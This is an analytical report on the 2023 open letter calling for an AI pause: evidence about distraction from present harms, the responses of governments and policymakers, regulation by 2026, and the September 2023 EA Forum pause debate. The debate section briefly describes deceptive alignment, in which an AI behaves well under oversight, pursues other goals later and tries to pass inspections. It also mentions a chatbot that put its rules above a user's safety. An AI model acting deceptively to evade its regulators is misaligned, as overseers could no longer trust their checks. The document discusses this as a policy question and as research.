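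The paper's best evidence for distraction comes from the second study, in which people who read the existential headlines rated the significance of immediate harms 0.42 lower on a ten-point scale. The corrected P value was 0.051, just above the usual significance threshold of 0.05. But the third study looked for the same effect and found a rise of 0.11, which is indistinguishable from zero. Readers in the second study also rated immediate harms as more likely, by 0.36, but this result was not significant after correction either and did not reappear. Hoes and Gilardi conclude that there is no consistent evidence of distraction, which is a fair summary of rather noisy results.

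In every group, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones. They rated the impact of the two, if they happened, as about equal, which is odd because one could mean the end of humanity. Perhaps many respondents did not take the existential statements literally, or gave high ratings to anything that sounded bad. Either would make the impact ratings a poor measure, including the one that came closest to showing distraction.

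Some people worried about extinction thought the study settled the question. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, a post on LessWrong, said that the claim "simply is not true" and that Hoes could hardly be biased in favour of existential risk, since she had called it "sci-fi doom" when she announced the paper. Hoes was more careful in a University of Zurich press release, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

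Her caution is justified, because the experiments measure worry, and a respondent can rate both bias and extinction nine out of ten, whereas a legislator has limited committee time and a foundation has a fixed budget. Participants also read only five headlines, much less than the months of coverage that followed the letter. And the mechanisms that Nature described, a race between countries and a narrow choice of experts, could operate without changing any newspaper reader's opinion of algorithmic bias. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI systems as humanlike, similarly treats the experiments as evidence against distraction in individuals and leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators.

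It would be hard to tell whether the letter drew the attention of governments and foundations away from present harms. Comparing the number of hearings, bills and grants on bias or labour before and after the spring of 2023 would not be enough, because ChatGPT was making every aspect of AI more prominent at the same time. The counts could rise even if talk of extinction had taken some of the attention that present harms would otherwise have received. Measuring that loss would require knowing how much attention they would have received that year without the letter.

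## Governments and policy professionals: what the letter moved

FLI had asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies did not pause, but no government imposed one. Officials in Washington, Paris and Brussels responded to the letter within three weeks, but they mostly used it to argue for work they had already started.

### The official replies

At a White House briefing on 30 March 2023, Peter Doocy asked whether the government would regulate AI, as the letter's signatories wanted. Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre announced nothing new. According to the White House's *Press Briefing by Press Secretary Karine Jean-Pierre* (2023), she answered that the administration had already addressed a number of the letter's concerns in its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights of October 2022. She also said, at least five times in a few minutes, that a "comprehensive process" was under way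 to give the federal government a single approach to AI.

The Blueprint is a 73-page statement of principles with no legal force. As Hendrix pointed out on the day the letter became news, the Blueprint calls for developers to test systems before release and to accept that the result might be not deploying a system, or withdrawing it. That would stop a product that had failed a test, whereas FLI wanted to stop the training run before there was a product to test.

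On 4 April Biden told his science advisers that technology companies must make sure their products are safe before releasing them. A month later Vice President Kamala Harris met the heads of several AI companies and told them that they had an "ethical, moral, and legal responsibility" for safety (PBS, *White House holds news briefing as Biden plans to meet with Congress*). In the White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023), officials introduced that week's new measures, including a public exercise in which thousands of outsiders would evaluate the companies' models. They presented the measures as an extension of what the administration had already done.

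UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific organisation, also responded on 30 March. Its director-general, Audrey Azoulay, called for stronger ethical rules and said she was reacting to the experts who had demanded a moratorium, according to Ghana News Agency's *UNESCO calls for stronger ethical rules for artificial intelligence*. She wanted governments to implement UNESCO's recommendation on the ethics of AI, which, as Fox News noted, all 193 member states had adopted in November 2021. The Future of Life Institute wrote a day later that UNESCO had "leveraged" the letter to hurry its members along. That description is fair, since Azoulay made the connection herself, but the recommendation was sixteen months old and had nothing to do with a pause.

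A third response that day came from outside government. The Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a research nonprofit in Washington, filed a 46-page complaint against OpenAI, *In the Matter of OpenAI* (2023), with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency. CAIDP called GPT-4 "biased, deceptive, and a risk to privacy and public safety". Much of its evidence came from OpenAI, which had admitted that its safeguards were "limited and remain brittle" and that the model could reproduce demeaning stereotypes about marginalised groups. CAIDP argued that OpenAI had therefore released GPT-4 knowing the risks. It also cited "Stochastic Parrots", this time accurately, for a claim about bias.

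CAIDP asked the FTC to investigate OpenAI and block further commercial releases of GPT-4 until safeguards were in place. In some ways this was a better-designed request for a halt than FLI's, because it named one company and one product and went to an agency with the legal power to prohibit unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2021 the FTC had used that power to make a photo app developer delete models built from users' pictures, and in 2022 it made another company destroy algorithms derived from children's data. But CAIDP's request would have stopped releases and let training continue, whereas FLI's would have done the reverse.

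The FTC was slow to respond. At an open meeting on 18 May, a CAIDP fellow, Christabel Randolph, told the commissioners that nobody had acknowledged the complaint. CAIDP filed a supplement on 10 July, and shortly afterwards the New York Times and the Wall Street Journal reported that the FTC had opened an investigation. *In the Matter of OPEN AI (Federal Trade Commission 2023)* (2023), CAIDP's running account of the case, presents this as the investigation the nonprofit had asked for and finds that the FTC's questions closely follow its complaint. In mid-November CAIDP was still asking the FTC for an order. Italy acted much faster. On 31 March its data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy, and the block lasted about four weeks. This was the closest any government came to imposing a pause that spring, but it applied to a chatbot already on the market, which FLI had not sought to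 pause.

The most detailed official response came on 17 April (MLex, *EU lawmakers call for international rules on 'very powerful' AI systems*, 2023), when twelve members of the European Parliament (2023) published their own open letter. They came from five political groups and included Dragoş Tudorache and Brando Benifei, who were leading the Parliament's work on the AI Act, the EU's planned law on AI. They shared some of the concerns in FLI's letter, disagreed with "some of its more alarmist statements", and said they agreed with its core message, which they took to be that powerful AI needed significant political attention. This reading is generous, since the first sentence of FLI's letter is a request to stop training.

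They promised to write rules into the AI Act for foundation models, the general-purpose models on which other products are built. The draft Act covered particular high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, and was poorly suited to models with thousands of possible uses. They also asked Biden and the European Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, to convene a global summit on governing very powerful AI. They asked companies for more transparency and "an ever-increasing sense of responsibility", but not for a pause. Tudorache called the request for a pause "unnecessarily alarmist" but also "another signal", according to DPTribune's *EU seeks AI regulation*.

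The British government published a white paper on AI regulation on 29 March, the day most people first heard of the letter. It proposed leaving AI to existing regulators, with no new law for the time being. In June the government chose Ian Hogarth to chair its new Foundation Model Taskforce, which had £100 million in initial funding. Hogarth, a technology investor, had signed the letter and written an essay in the Financial Times in April calling for a slower race to "God-like AI". The taskforce did not adopt the letter's request for a pause. It became the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 and is now called the AI Security Institute. Its staff test models that companies continue to train.

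### What Americans told pollsters

Elected officials had some reason to think a pause would be popular. In early April 2023 the polling company YouGov told more than 20,000 American adults that over 1,000 technology leaders had signed an open letter calling for a pause of at least six months on certain large AI systems, because of profound risks to society and humanity. It then asked whether they would support or oppose a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. In total, 69% supported a pause (41% strongly and 28% somewhat), and 13% opposed it.

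The wording helps explain the size of the majority. Respondents heard the signatories' reason but no opposing argument, and they could take "some kinds of AI development" to mean the kinds they disliked. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked Americans about a pause on AI research later that month and found about half in favour and a quarter against. More people supported a pause than opposed it in both polls, but the margin depended a lot on the question. Neither question measured whether supporters cared enough about a pause to change their vote.

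### What policy professionals disliked, and what they proposed

Marc Rotenberg, CAIDP's president, signed the letter, as did Nicolas Miailhe, the founder of The Future Society, and several academics who work on AI governance. The Future of Life Institute's list of prominent signatories includes nobody from the large Washington think tanks. Two people who had written or studied AI policy told Hendrix what was wrong with the text.

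Alex Engler, the Brookings fellow who supported independent audits, thought the letter would have been more credible and effective if its hypotheticals had been "reasonably grounded in the reality" of large models. He wanted audits so that outsiders could check companies' claims and find out which new threats are real. Audits would also help to resolve the dispute over FLI's warnings without a halt, because neither FLI nor its critics can be very sure what the next model will do if nobody outside the laboratories has examined the models properly.

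Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a Brown University computer scientist who had co-written the Blueprint as a White House adviser, had nearly the opposite complaint. He liked the idea of researchers pausing together, but he wanted a plan for what would happen next, a pause that included deployed systems, and some acknowledgement of existing harms and of the safeguards others had already proposed. "I don't see this letter doing any of this," he said. That is a little harsh, because the letter's safety protocols and seven governance measures at least outline a plan. He was right about deployed systems and the safeguards. FLI cited the OECD's principles but not the Blueprint, the AI Act, or the voluntary AI risk management guidance that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had published in January.

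The Future of Life Institute (FLI) addressed some of this two weeks later in *Policymaking in the Pause* (2023), a fourteen-page brief that builds explicitly on the AI Act and the NIST framework. FLI noted that American organisations using the NIST framework could still choose to accept the risks they created for everyone else. It wanted independent auditors to certify general-purpose models before deployment, and strict liability for their developers, which means that a developer pays for harm even if the victim can't prove negligence. It also wanted governments to reserve a quarter of any national AI laboratory's resources for technical safety research, and quoted an estimate that only about 100 people worldwide worked on that full-time.

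The brief is most ambitious on compute. FLI wanted governments to make access to large amounts of specialised computing power conditional on a comprehensive risk assessment. Chip sellers and cloud providers would have to know their customers, and the chips would carry software that could alert regulators to an unauthorised training run. FLI argued that compute is easier to govern than talent, data or algorithms because officials can measure it and few companies make the chips. This is a much better answer on verification than the letter had offered. FLI still didn't set a threshold, but it reproduced an estimate by Ben Cottier of the research group Epoch that GPT-4 had taken about eight times as much compute as the next largest model.

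The seven recommendations in FLI's brief don't quite match the letter's seven requests. The brief omits the request for institutions to cope with economic and political disruption, which was the letter's vaguest and perhaps its most expensive. FLI argued that a pause would "hold the moving target still" while governments began the work.

In a post titled *FLI report*, a reader on an AI safety forum thought the brief pointed in reasonable directions on existential risk but was "far from shovel-ready". The reader also attacked the idea of requiring watermarks in AI models so that developers can trace leaks, and asked what Meta could have done if LLaMA, which had leaked in March, had carried one. FLI answered that a watermark allows legal action against identifiable leakers. That might deter an employee or a research partner, but it does nothing about the copies already on other people's computers.

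In July 2023, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues published *Frontier AI Regulation*, which comes closer to something a legislator could use. Markus Anderljung worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research group in Oxford, and his many co-authors included people at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They argued that the most capable models could develop dangerous abilities unexpectedly, that developers struggle to prevent misuse of deployed models, and that models spread quickly. They wanted regulators to set safety standards, require developers to register and report, and have the power to enforce compliance, possibly through licences. Developers would assess risks before deployment, let outsiders examine the model, use the results to decide whether and how to release it, and continue monitoring it afterwards.

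Some of these people had also supported FLI. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar in Toronto, and Shahar Avin, who studies existential risk at Cambridge, signed the pause letter and co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*. Their co-authors included Anton Korinek, whose blueprint for an AI agency FLI had recommended in its brief, and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, who had signed the rival AAAI letter. They could agree on rules because these did not require an immediate halt. A regulator might refuse permission for one model, for a stated reason, and let the others proceed. *Frontier AI Regulation* discusses the risk that companies will help write rules that suit them and burden smaller rivals. FLI's pause carried less of this risk, since it would have hurt the leading companies most.

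### The seven requests by late 2026

The pause never happened, but legislators and officials acted on much of what FLI proposed alongside it. The table shows what was in place, or enacted but not yet in effect, by October 2026.

| What FLI asked for | EU | US states | US federal government | UK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulators dedicated to AI | The AI Office in the European Commission, plus national authorities | New York's law provides for an office to oversee frontier developers | No regulator; a federal centre tests models | No regulator; the AI Security Institute tests models |
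| Tracking of capable systems and large pools of compute | Developers must notify the Commission of models trained with over 10^25 FLOP | California and New York regulate developers of models above 10^26 FLOP | Reporting duty above 10^26 FLOP from October 2023, revoked in January 2025 | No legal duty |
| Provenance and watermarking | The AI Act requires detectable marking of synthetic content | California has similar duties for large providers | Technical guidance | No general duty |
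| Auditing and certification | Conformity assessments for high-risk systems, postponed to 2027 and 2028 | California makes large developers publish how they use outside assessors | Voluntary standards | Voluntary testing |
| Liability for harm | Revised product liability rules cover software, from December 2026 | General law; Californian defendants can't blame an AI's autonomy | No statute | General law |
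| Public funding for safety research | Research grants | California has plans for a public computing cluster | Research grants | £100 million at first for what became the AI Security Institute |
| Institutions to cope with disruption | Nothing on the scale FLI meant | Study commissions | Nothing on the scale FLI meant | Nothing on the scale FLI meant |

The EU has done the most, and it is the only one of the four with a dedicated regulator that can fine the developers of general-purpose models across a whole market. Even there, auditing is weaker than FLI wanted. The developers of most high-risk systems assess their own products, and in July 2026 the EU postponed the duties for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028 (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*). FLI saw this weakness early, and its advice on the final negotiations over the Act had separate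 sections on third-party assessments, loopholes and the AI Office (Future of Life Institute, 2023).

Legislators came closest to the letter when they set compute thresholds, because they had to put a number on something like "more powerful than GPT-4". Epoch estimates that GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP to train. The EU's threshold is about half of that, and the American one is about five times as high. Developers of models above the threshold have duties to report, test or publish, but they may continue training. *Frontier AI Regulation* gave 10^26 as a possible starting point three months before President Biden used the same number in his executive order on AI. The order may have taken the number from the paper, but the timing doesn't prove it.

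Liability law has changed least. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022, which FLI supported, but withdrew it in 2025. The EU's revised product liability rules still help people injured by defective software, because they don't have to prove that anyone was at fault. In the United States, *Liability Rules and Standards* explains that people often can't prove, or even recognise, that an AI system harmed them. It is part of a report by NTIA, a federal agency that advises the president on telecommunications. NTIA recommended ways to get victims more information, but its report can't give anyone a right to sue.

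None of these governments made access to computing power depend on a risk assessment, or adopted FLI's most unusual idea, chips that would warn regulators of an unauthorised training run. A government would need these measures to enforce a pause. The proposals that governments did adopt mostly suit a world in which training continues.

### How much of this was the letter's doing

Much of what looks like a response to the letter was under way before it. The European Commission had proposed the AI Act in April 2021, and the EU's member states had added general-purpose AI to their version in December 2022. In the United States, the White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, the same month that the government restricted exports of advanced chips to China. NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework in January 2023. Hendrix noted that legislators had introduced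 AI bills or resolutions in at least 17 states in 2022. The British government announced its plan for a taskforce on foundation models in March 2023, before FLI published the letter.

CAIDP's complaint is the clearest test of the letter's influence, because it looks like a result of the letter. It arrived a day after the news broke and asked for a halt, and FLI's FAQ listed it among signs of a momentum that went "far beyond FLI's efforts". But CAIDP had announced the complaint on 20 March, two days before the date on the letter, and in that announcement Rotenberg and his colleague Merve Hickok had already asked the FTC to "hit the pause button". The day before the announcement, CAIDP had given a presentation on a moratorium for generative AI. Rotenberg may have known about FLI's plan, since FLI was privately approaching potential signatories at the time. But he and Hickok had been calling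 for legislation in the New York Times since 6 March, so they would very probably have filed the complaint anyway.

The best evidence of the letter's influence comes from officials who mentioned it, as Azoulay and the twelve members of the European Parliament did. It gave Azoulay an occasion to promote a neglected recommendation. The members of Parliament were more explicit about their motives. Before mentioning the letter, they wrote that the arrival and rapid improvement of powerful AI had prompted them to reflect. Their promise of rules for foundation models mattered, since the final Act has such rules. FLI may have contributed more to those rules through ordinary lobbying than through the letter. Before it wrote the letter, it had been pressing the EU to cover general-purpose AI and had published a definition of it.

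Tegmark made a much larger claim for the letter in a September interview with The Guardian (2023), six months after publication. He called it a success that had had "more impact than I thought it would", and pointed to US Senate hearings with technology executives and the British government's summit on AI safety, planned for November. But Congress was holding hearings before the letter, and Hickok had testified at one in the House of Representatives on 8 March, two weeks before the letter's date. The Senate hearing with Altman in May got far more attention, but ChatGPT's popularity is enough to explain why senators wanted to question its maker.

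He had a better case with the summit. The twelve members of the European Parliament had asked for one in a letter responding to FLI's, and Hogarth's taskforce helped the British government prepare it. FLI tried to use the connection, reminding Prime Minister Rishi Sunak of its open letter and the more than 30,000 signatories in the introduction to *FLI recommendations for the UK Global AI Safety Summit*. But by the time Sunak announced the summit in June, Hinton had left Google to warn about AI, and the heads of the leading laboratories had signed the one-sentence statement on extinction. Those events might have led to the summit without the letter.

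Aguirre was more careful on the letter's first anniversary. He wrote that it had sparked a global debate, but listed the year's "flurry of regulatory activity" without saying that the letter had caused it. He applauded Biden's executive order, which directed developers to share safety test results with the government; the declaration that 28 countries signed at the summit; and the European Parliament's vote for the AI Act. He also wrote that the most powerful systems were still "largely ungoverned" and that companies bore little or no liability when people used their systems to do harm. Results were weakest in Washington. The Future of Life Institute's *Developing possible AI rules for the US* claims that several proposals in Congress reflected the institute's 2023 brief, but proposals are not binding.

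Of the three items on Aguirre's list, the AI Act is the most durable, but the Commission had proposed it almost two years before the letter. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and the declaration was never binding.

By September 2023, Tegmark had changed his argument for a pause. The letter had put the halt first, with safety protocols to be developed during it. He now told The Guardian that companies should stop making more powerful models until the models met agreed safety standards, and that agreeing on the standards "will naturally cause the pause". This is easier to ask of a government, because officials write safety standards all the time, even those who would never order a whole industry to stop. It also makes the pause depend entirely on how strict the standards are, and the companies would have a say in that.

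## The September 2023 debate among safety researchers

In September 2023, the month Tegmark told The Guardian that safety standards would bring about a pause, other people who feared extinction from AI were debating whether a pause would make it less likely. Ben West, of the Centre for Effective Altruism, had invited a group of them to write essays on the Effective Altruism Forum. West (2023), in *AI Pause Debate Week*, traced the debate to the letter. He doubted that the letter would stop anyone from training AI, but it had drawn attention to slowing AI down as a way to reduce existential risk, and he thought much about that idea was still uncertain. He loosely borrowed the format from Cato Unbound, an online magazine in which one author writes a lead essay and others respond.

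According to the EA Forum's list of posts, *AI Pause Debate (2023)*, three of the main essays appeared within twenty minutes of each other on 16 September. David Manheim, a policy researcher, wrote about what a pause would involve. Nora Belrose, who studied the inner workings of neural networks at the nonprofit laboratory EleutherAI, argued that a pause would backfire. Thomas Larsen of the Center for AI Policy, an American advocacy group, proposed legislation. Over the next four days, the forum also published essays by Rob Bensinger of MIRI; Matthew Barnett, the forecaster who had disliked the idea of signing the letter because of the signal it sent; and Holly Elmore, an activist who had previously worked on animal welfare.

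The blogger Scott Alexander (2023) summarised the debate in October in *Pause For Thought*. He found that most of the writers had stated their positions and not engaged further. The real arguing took place in the 167 comments under Belrose's essay. Manheim's essay, which Manheim had meant as the frame for the whole debate, has ten comments.

### Five kinds of pause

The participants all thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about what a pause was. Alexander sorted their positions into five kinds, and the table shows how much these differ on when training would stop and restart.

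| Kind of pause | When training stops | When it resumes | Who defended it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pause | Now | After six months, or some other fixed time | FLI's letter, but nobody in the debate as a main position |
| Surgical pause | Just before AI becomes dangerous | When the leading developers have used up their lead | An anonymous researcher at a major AI laboratory |
| Regulatory pause | Soon | When a regulator exists that can approve or refuse new models | Manheim, Larsen |
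| Total stop | As soon as possible | When someone knows how to make AI safe, perhaps decades later | Bensinger, Elmore |
| No pause | Never | | Belrose |

Alexander thought the organisers had been unable to find anyone to argue for the letter's request, although several participants had signed it. He called the letter a "watered-down compromise that nobody really supported". This fits what Struckman and Kupiec had heard from the MIT signatories, but it is a little too strong. Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, wrote that a voluntary and temporary moratorium still seemed "an obviously good idea" to him, though he didn't think it would noticeably raise humanity's chance of surviving AI.

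Most people in the debate thought a six-month pause would change nothing, because they expected the companies to need longer than that to prepare their next big training run. Altman's statements about GPT-5 suggest that they were right about OpenAI.

A surgical pause is timed to be most useful to safety researchers. They learn more from advanced models than from weak ones, so the time to stop is just before AI becomes dangerous, and the time to resume is just before a less careful rival catches up. If the rival is two years behind, Alexander wrote, the right length is 1.9999 years. But nobody knows where the dangerous point is or how large the lead is. Elmore added that a pause one step short of superintelligence would be very precarious, because a single violation could be fatal, and that campaigners can't schedule a pause precisely, since nobody knows how long it takes to win political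 support. Her objections are good, but the main reason to wait still holds, because the months near the danger are probably more useful to researchers than the months after GPT-4.

Confusion over kinds of pause damaged the debate. Barnett argued against an indefinite pause, and Manheim complained that almost nobody in the debate was proposing one. Barnett replied that tens of thousands of people had signed FLI's letter, that many others were asking for an indefinite pause, and that it was reasonable to take them at their word. He had a point, since the letter called for a pause of "at least" six months.

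### Manheim and Larsen: stopping in order to build a regulator

In *What's in a Pause?*, Manheim (2023) said it was meaningless to support or oppose a policy without details. Under the moratorium he described, companies would not have to withdraw existing systems, academics could keep studying them, and safety research could go on as long as it did not involve building something dangerous. Developers could also train systems if they showed them to be low-risk, though he admitted it was unclear how they would do so. He wanted standards that sort future models into those that are banned, those that need approval and those that anyone may deploy, much as the EU's AI Act sorts applications.

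Although he supported a moratorium, he criticized the letter. He wrote that a voluntary six-month pause might be a valuable signal if it were not likely to be a smokescreen for "keep doing everything and delay releases slightly". He argued that nobody could monitor an immediate pause, and that if one company stopped, its least responsible rivals would gain an advantage. He considered the request a distraction from building institutions, but granted that it had widened the range of ideas people were willing to discuss.

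As an alternative, Manheim called for every country to pass a law that would, from 2025, ban training or deploying any system larger than GPT-4 unless an international body with the power to reject it had reviewed it. Because the ban would take effect by default, governments would have a strong reason to set up the body in time. Meanwhile, they would require developers of systems larger than GPT-3 to register their training data, precautions and expected capabilities. This is more concrete than anything in the letter, but "larger than GPT-4" has the same flaw as FLI's "more powerful than GPT-4". No country passed such a law.

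One reader objected that Manheim had mixed up two problems. He had justified urgency partly by citing harm AI could already do, such as a drug-discovery model that proposed chemical weapons, but that model was small and specialised, so a limit on frontier training would not have affected it. Manheim answered that governments need to track compute in either case. His answer supports tracking compute, but not the claim that a frontier pause would reduce today's harms, which Bender and her co-authors had also doubted.

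Larsen argued for something closer to ordinary legislation and said he was not advocating a pause at that time. He worried that if nothing else changed during a pause, somebody would build the same dangerous system slightly later, so he thought a pause was worthwhile only if governments used it to put lasting rules in place. He put the chance that AI would be capable of causing a catastrophe by 2030 at more than 20%.

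He wanted the American government to have a regulator that tracks AI development and advanced chips, protection for whistleblowers, and licences for the most advanced models. He also wanted it to have emergency powers to shut down a dangerous project or, if necessary, all frontier development. The president and then Congress could confirm a shutdown. Since any fixed definition of a frontier model would go out of date, he wanted the regulator to use several rough indicators together, including compute, spending and predicted capabilities, and to quickly approve software that clearly posed no catastrophic risk.

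Larsen also estimated that each year better methods were cutting the compute needed to build a dangerous system by a factor of about 2.5, while the compute available to the laboratories was growing about fourfold. An international agency would therefore have to keep lowering the amount of compute that anyone could use unmonitored. Yudkowsky had demanded a falling limit in his TIME article, and Larsen's estimates give a rough idea of how fast it would have to fall.

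A reader pointed out that the proposal is excellent if the regulator can tell dangerous models from safe ones, but otherwise may do little or may stop useful work. Alexander replied that regulators tend to fail in a predictable direction, by preventing good things along with the bad. He cited the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, writing that since its creation in 1975 the United States had had no major nuclear accident but had built hardly any new nuclear plants. This overlooks the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979. He thought such caution should depress someone who fears only more spam, but that someone who fears the end of the world should perhaps accept it.

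Alexander's argument depends on the regulator being able to detect the danger. Many people in the debate were worried about deceptive alignment, in which an AI system behaves well while humans have power over it and pursues other goals later. Unlike a nuclear reactor, such a system could try to pass its inspections, and a cautious regulator would approve it if it performed well enough. Alexander conceded that people who expect this have a reason to prefer a total stop.

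### Belrose: alignment needs better models

In *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, Belrose (2023) argued that a pause would make catastrophe more likely. She reasoned that nobody gets a complicated system right at the first attempt, so engineers use feedback from building it to find and correct mistakes. A pause would restrict alignment researchers to models no more powerful than GPT-4, which she considered pretty well aligned already.

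That last claim sounds odd, since users could easily trick GPT-4 into saying harmful things. Belrose answered that such tricks show a lack of robustness, which is different from a lack of alignment. A human assistant who sincerely tries to help can still fall for a con artist. She also thought that too much resistance to manipulation could be harmful, because it may lead a system to treat its users as adversaries. Her example was a Bing chatbot that told someone its rules mattered more than not harming them.

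Belrose also argued that alignment researchers had achieved little before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, when they had nothing like a general intelligence to study and relied on theory, philosophical argument and small experiments. MIRI had admitted that its research had failed, she wrote, and the main argument of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had aged badly. She expected a pause to bring back the conditions that existed before GPT-3, with plausible but false ideas becoming orthodoxy because nobody could test them.

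In the comments, Daniel Filan replied that Bostrom had got some things right and had described something like the direction the field later took. Alexander's summary of the long argument that followed was that Bostrom had made some useful theoretical points and a number of practical guesses, most of which now looked outdated. But even if Belrose is right about the period before 2020, that period is a poor model of the pause FLI proposed, because researchers would have had GPT-4 during the pause, whereas in 2015 they had no capable language model. When Alexander asked a handful of alignment researchers, they told him they still had plenty of work to do with GPT-4. He admitted this was thin evidence, but it suggests they could have kept busy for six months. Belrose's worry would be much more serious for a ten-year pause.

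Belrose was also more optimistic than most of her readers about alignment itself. She wrote that we can't see or adjust most of what goes on in a child's brain, yet most children grow up reasonably decent. A neural network is a computer program, and its developers can read and change every number inside it. They train it by gradient descent, a procedure that repeatedly calculates how to nudge all those numbers so that the system scores slightly better. She expected training to remove a secret plan to murder people, because such a plan would not improve the score.

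One of Belrose's critics argued that planning and gathering knowledge help on many tasks, and that a system trained to be good at them might come to value power as a means to almost anything. Others, including Steven Byrnes and Rafael Harth, thought the techniques that had made chatbots polite could equally produce deceptive alignment, so good behaviour was no evidence of good goals and might even be worrying. Belrose replied that to internalise a goal is just to keep pursuing it in new situations, so the question is how neural networks generalise from their training, and that researchers already know a fair amount about this.

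Her reply makes the disagreement testable in principle. One commenter suggested training a model to betray other players in a game, then counting how many rounds of further training it takes to make the model stop. Another doubted that current techniques could distinguish a model that behaves well everywhere from one that has learned to behave well only in situations its trainers check. Alexander recorded the question as unresolved.

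### Gradual progress and the overhang

Even supporters of a pause worried about one objection, which concerned what would happen when it ended. Belrose thought that almost all the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI came from fast takeoff, a sudden leap in which one or a few systems become far more capable than anything before them. If each system is only modestly better than the last, people can study it, correct it and use well-tested older systems to help control it. After a leap, they may have only one chance to get it right. Pessimists agree with her on this, and she quoted Yudkowsky in support.

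A pause might cause such a leap through an overhang, the stock of hardware and methods that builds up while training is halted. When the halt ends, every developer uses the whole stock at once. Hassabis's programmer in a garage is the extreme case. Belrose estimated that AI systems would run at least 16 times faster after a ten-year pause and 256 times faster after a twenty-year pause if the computing power that a given sum buys kept doubling every two and a half years, as it had between 2006 and 2021. Existing models would also improve during the pause, since cheaper computing makes it practical for a model to produce many answers, compare them and check its own work.

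Her figures are for ten and twenty years. Over six months, the same trend improves hardware by about 15%. But developers also spend more on each training run and find better methods, so her hardware trend alone understates the overhang.

A rough calculation, which nobody in the debate made, accounts for all of this. Suppose that the compute used in the largest training runs grows fivefold a year, and that better methods triple what developers get from the same compute each year. Effective compute, which is compute adjusted for better methods, then grows fifteenfold a year, or about 3.9 times (the square root of 15) in six months. Larsen's somewhat lower rates, of 4 and 2.5, would give about 3.2 times. The calculation assumes that growth continues through the halt as it would have without one.

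| Length of halt | Compute, at 5x a year | Methods, at 3x a year | Both together | Hardware alone, at Belrose's rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 2.2x | 1.7x | 3.9x | 1.15x |
| 1 year | 5x | 3x | 15x | 1.3x |
| 3 years | 125x | 27x | 3,375x | 2.3x |
| 10 years | about 10 million x | about 59,000x | over 500 billion x | 16x |

OpenAI used roughly 65 times as much raw compute for GPT-4 as for GPT-3. Six months of growth in raw compute, 2.2 times, is about a fifth of that step if each doubling counts equally. Even the full 3.9 times is far smaller than 65, which leaves out any gains from better methods between the two models. The industry was already making much larger jumps between generations than a six-month pause could have caused.

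Alexander's claim that a simple pause would do harm by replacing gradual progress with sudden progress is a weak objection to the letter. The model a company trained the day after a six-month pause would be no larger than the one it would have trained that day anyway. The pause would only have removed any models in between, which people could have used to learn about the next one, and in six months there might have been one such model or none.

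The objection is strong if the halt lasts several years. If raw compute grows fivefold a year, it takes a little over two and a half years to increase by as much as it did from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Between those two models, OpenAI released others, including the one behind ChatGPT, and researchers could learn from each. After a three-year halt, developers could make a jump at least that large without any intermediate models.

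The assumption of constant growth becomes less believable as the halt gets longer, and the last row of the table is absurd. Larsen expected a pause to leave some lasting delay, because GPT-4 had made it much easier for OpenAI to raise money, and companies that could not train new models would attract less. Alexander noted that methods might improve slightly more slowly with fewer large models to test them on. A commenter on Larsen's essay thought a great deal depended on chip makers, who plan years ahead but might shelve a factory or two if their best customers could no longer train bigger models. For six months, with the chips already on order, constant growth is a fair assumption and the overhang is small. For three years it is probably too high, but even if a halt cut the logarithmic growth rate in half, effective compute would still grow about 58-fold by the end.

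Belrose's argument is also in some tension with one of her reasons for expecting gradual progress, which was that returns to compute diminish fairly sharply. If they do, a given stock of unused compute produces a smaller leap in capability than the increase in compute suggests, which makes the overhang less worrying. She could still worry about long halts, since a large enough increase makes up for diminishing returns, but this is another reason to discount the objection for short ones.

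Supporters of a long pause answered the overhang objection by proposing to end the pause slowly. Elmore mentioned a proposal for scheduled increases in the compute that developers may use, and one commenter wanted regulators to raise the limit step by step and test the models trained at each level. Belrose had already argued in her essay that, even during a phase-out, the compute available to developers would grow faster than it would have without a pause, and that politicians were unlikely to produce a careful schedule. Zach Stein-Perlman, another participant, told Alexander by email that a government might end its pause early because a rival was catching up, and so release the overhang at a bad moment. A phase-out works only if governments keep control of it, so the objection to long pauses is partly about politics.

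### What real governments would do

Belrose wanted people to judge the pause that governments would actually impose, not the one its advocates had in mind. She expected it to leave out some important countries and to ignore hardware. Illegal laboratories would rent computers abroad, legal laboratories would exploit loopholes in the definition of a frontier model, and the least careful researchers would work remotely for companies in countries without a pause. She also expected that safety research would need official approval and that the question of when to lift the pause would become a culture war.

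Readers challenged Belrose's predictions and also her argument that, because governments do not pause most new technologies, the burden of proof lay with advocates of a pause. One reader of the LessWrong version, *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire (Guest Post)*, replied that most technologies have essentially no risk of causing a global catastrophe, so anyone who thinks AI's risk is significant has already met much of the burden. When someone described the proposed pause as a stop-gap until international rules were ready, Belrose objected that its supporters could not assume it would lead to a global agreement. Without one, the pause would apply in only a few countries, which was the case she had criticised.

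Participants disagreed about whether a global agreement was possible. Gerald Monroe, a commenter, thought the history of nuclear weapons showed that it was not, since several countries had built them. Manheim thought the same history showed that agreements could work, because fewer countries have the bomb than would have had it without treaties. He also cited the successful bans on ozone-destroying chemicals and human cloning. Belrose thought AI would be too useful for such comparisons to hold. This seems right about chemicals that had substitutes, but nuclear weapons were very useful too, and treaties still slowed their spread without preventing it.

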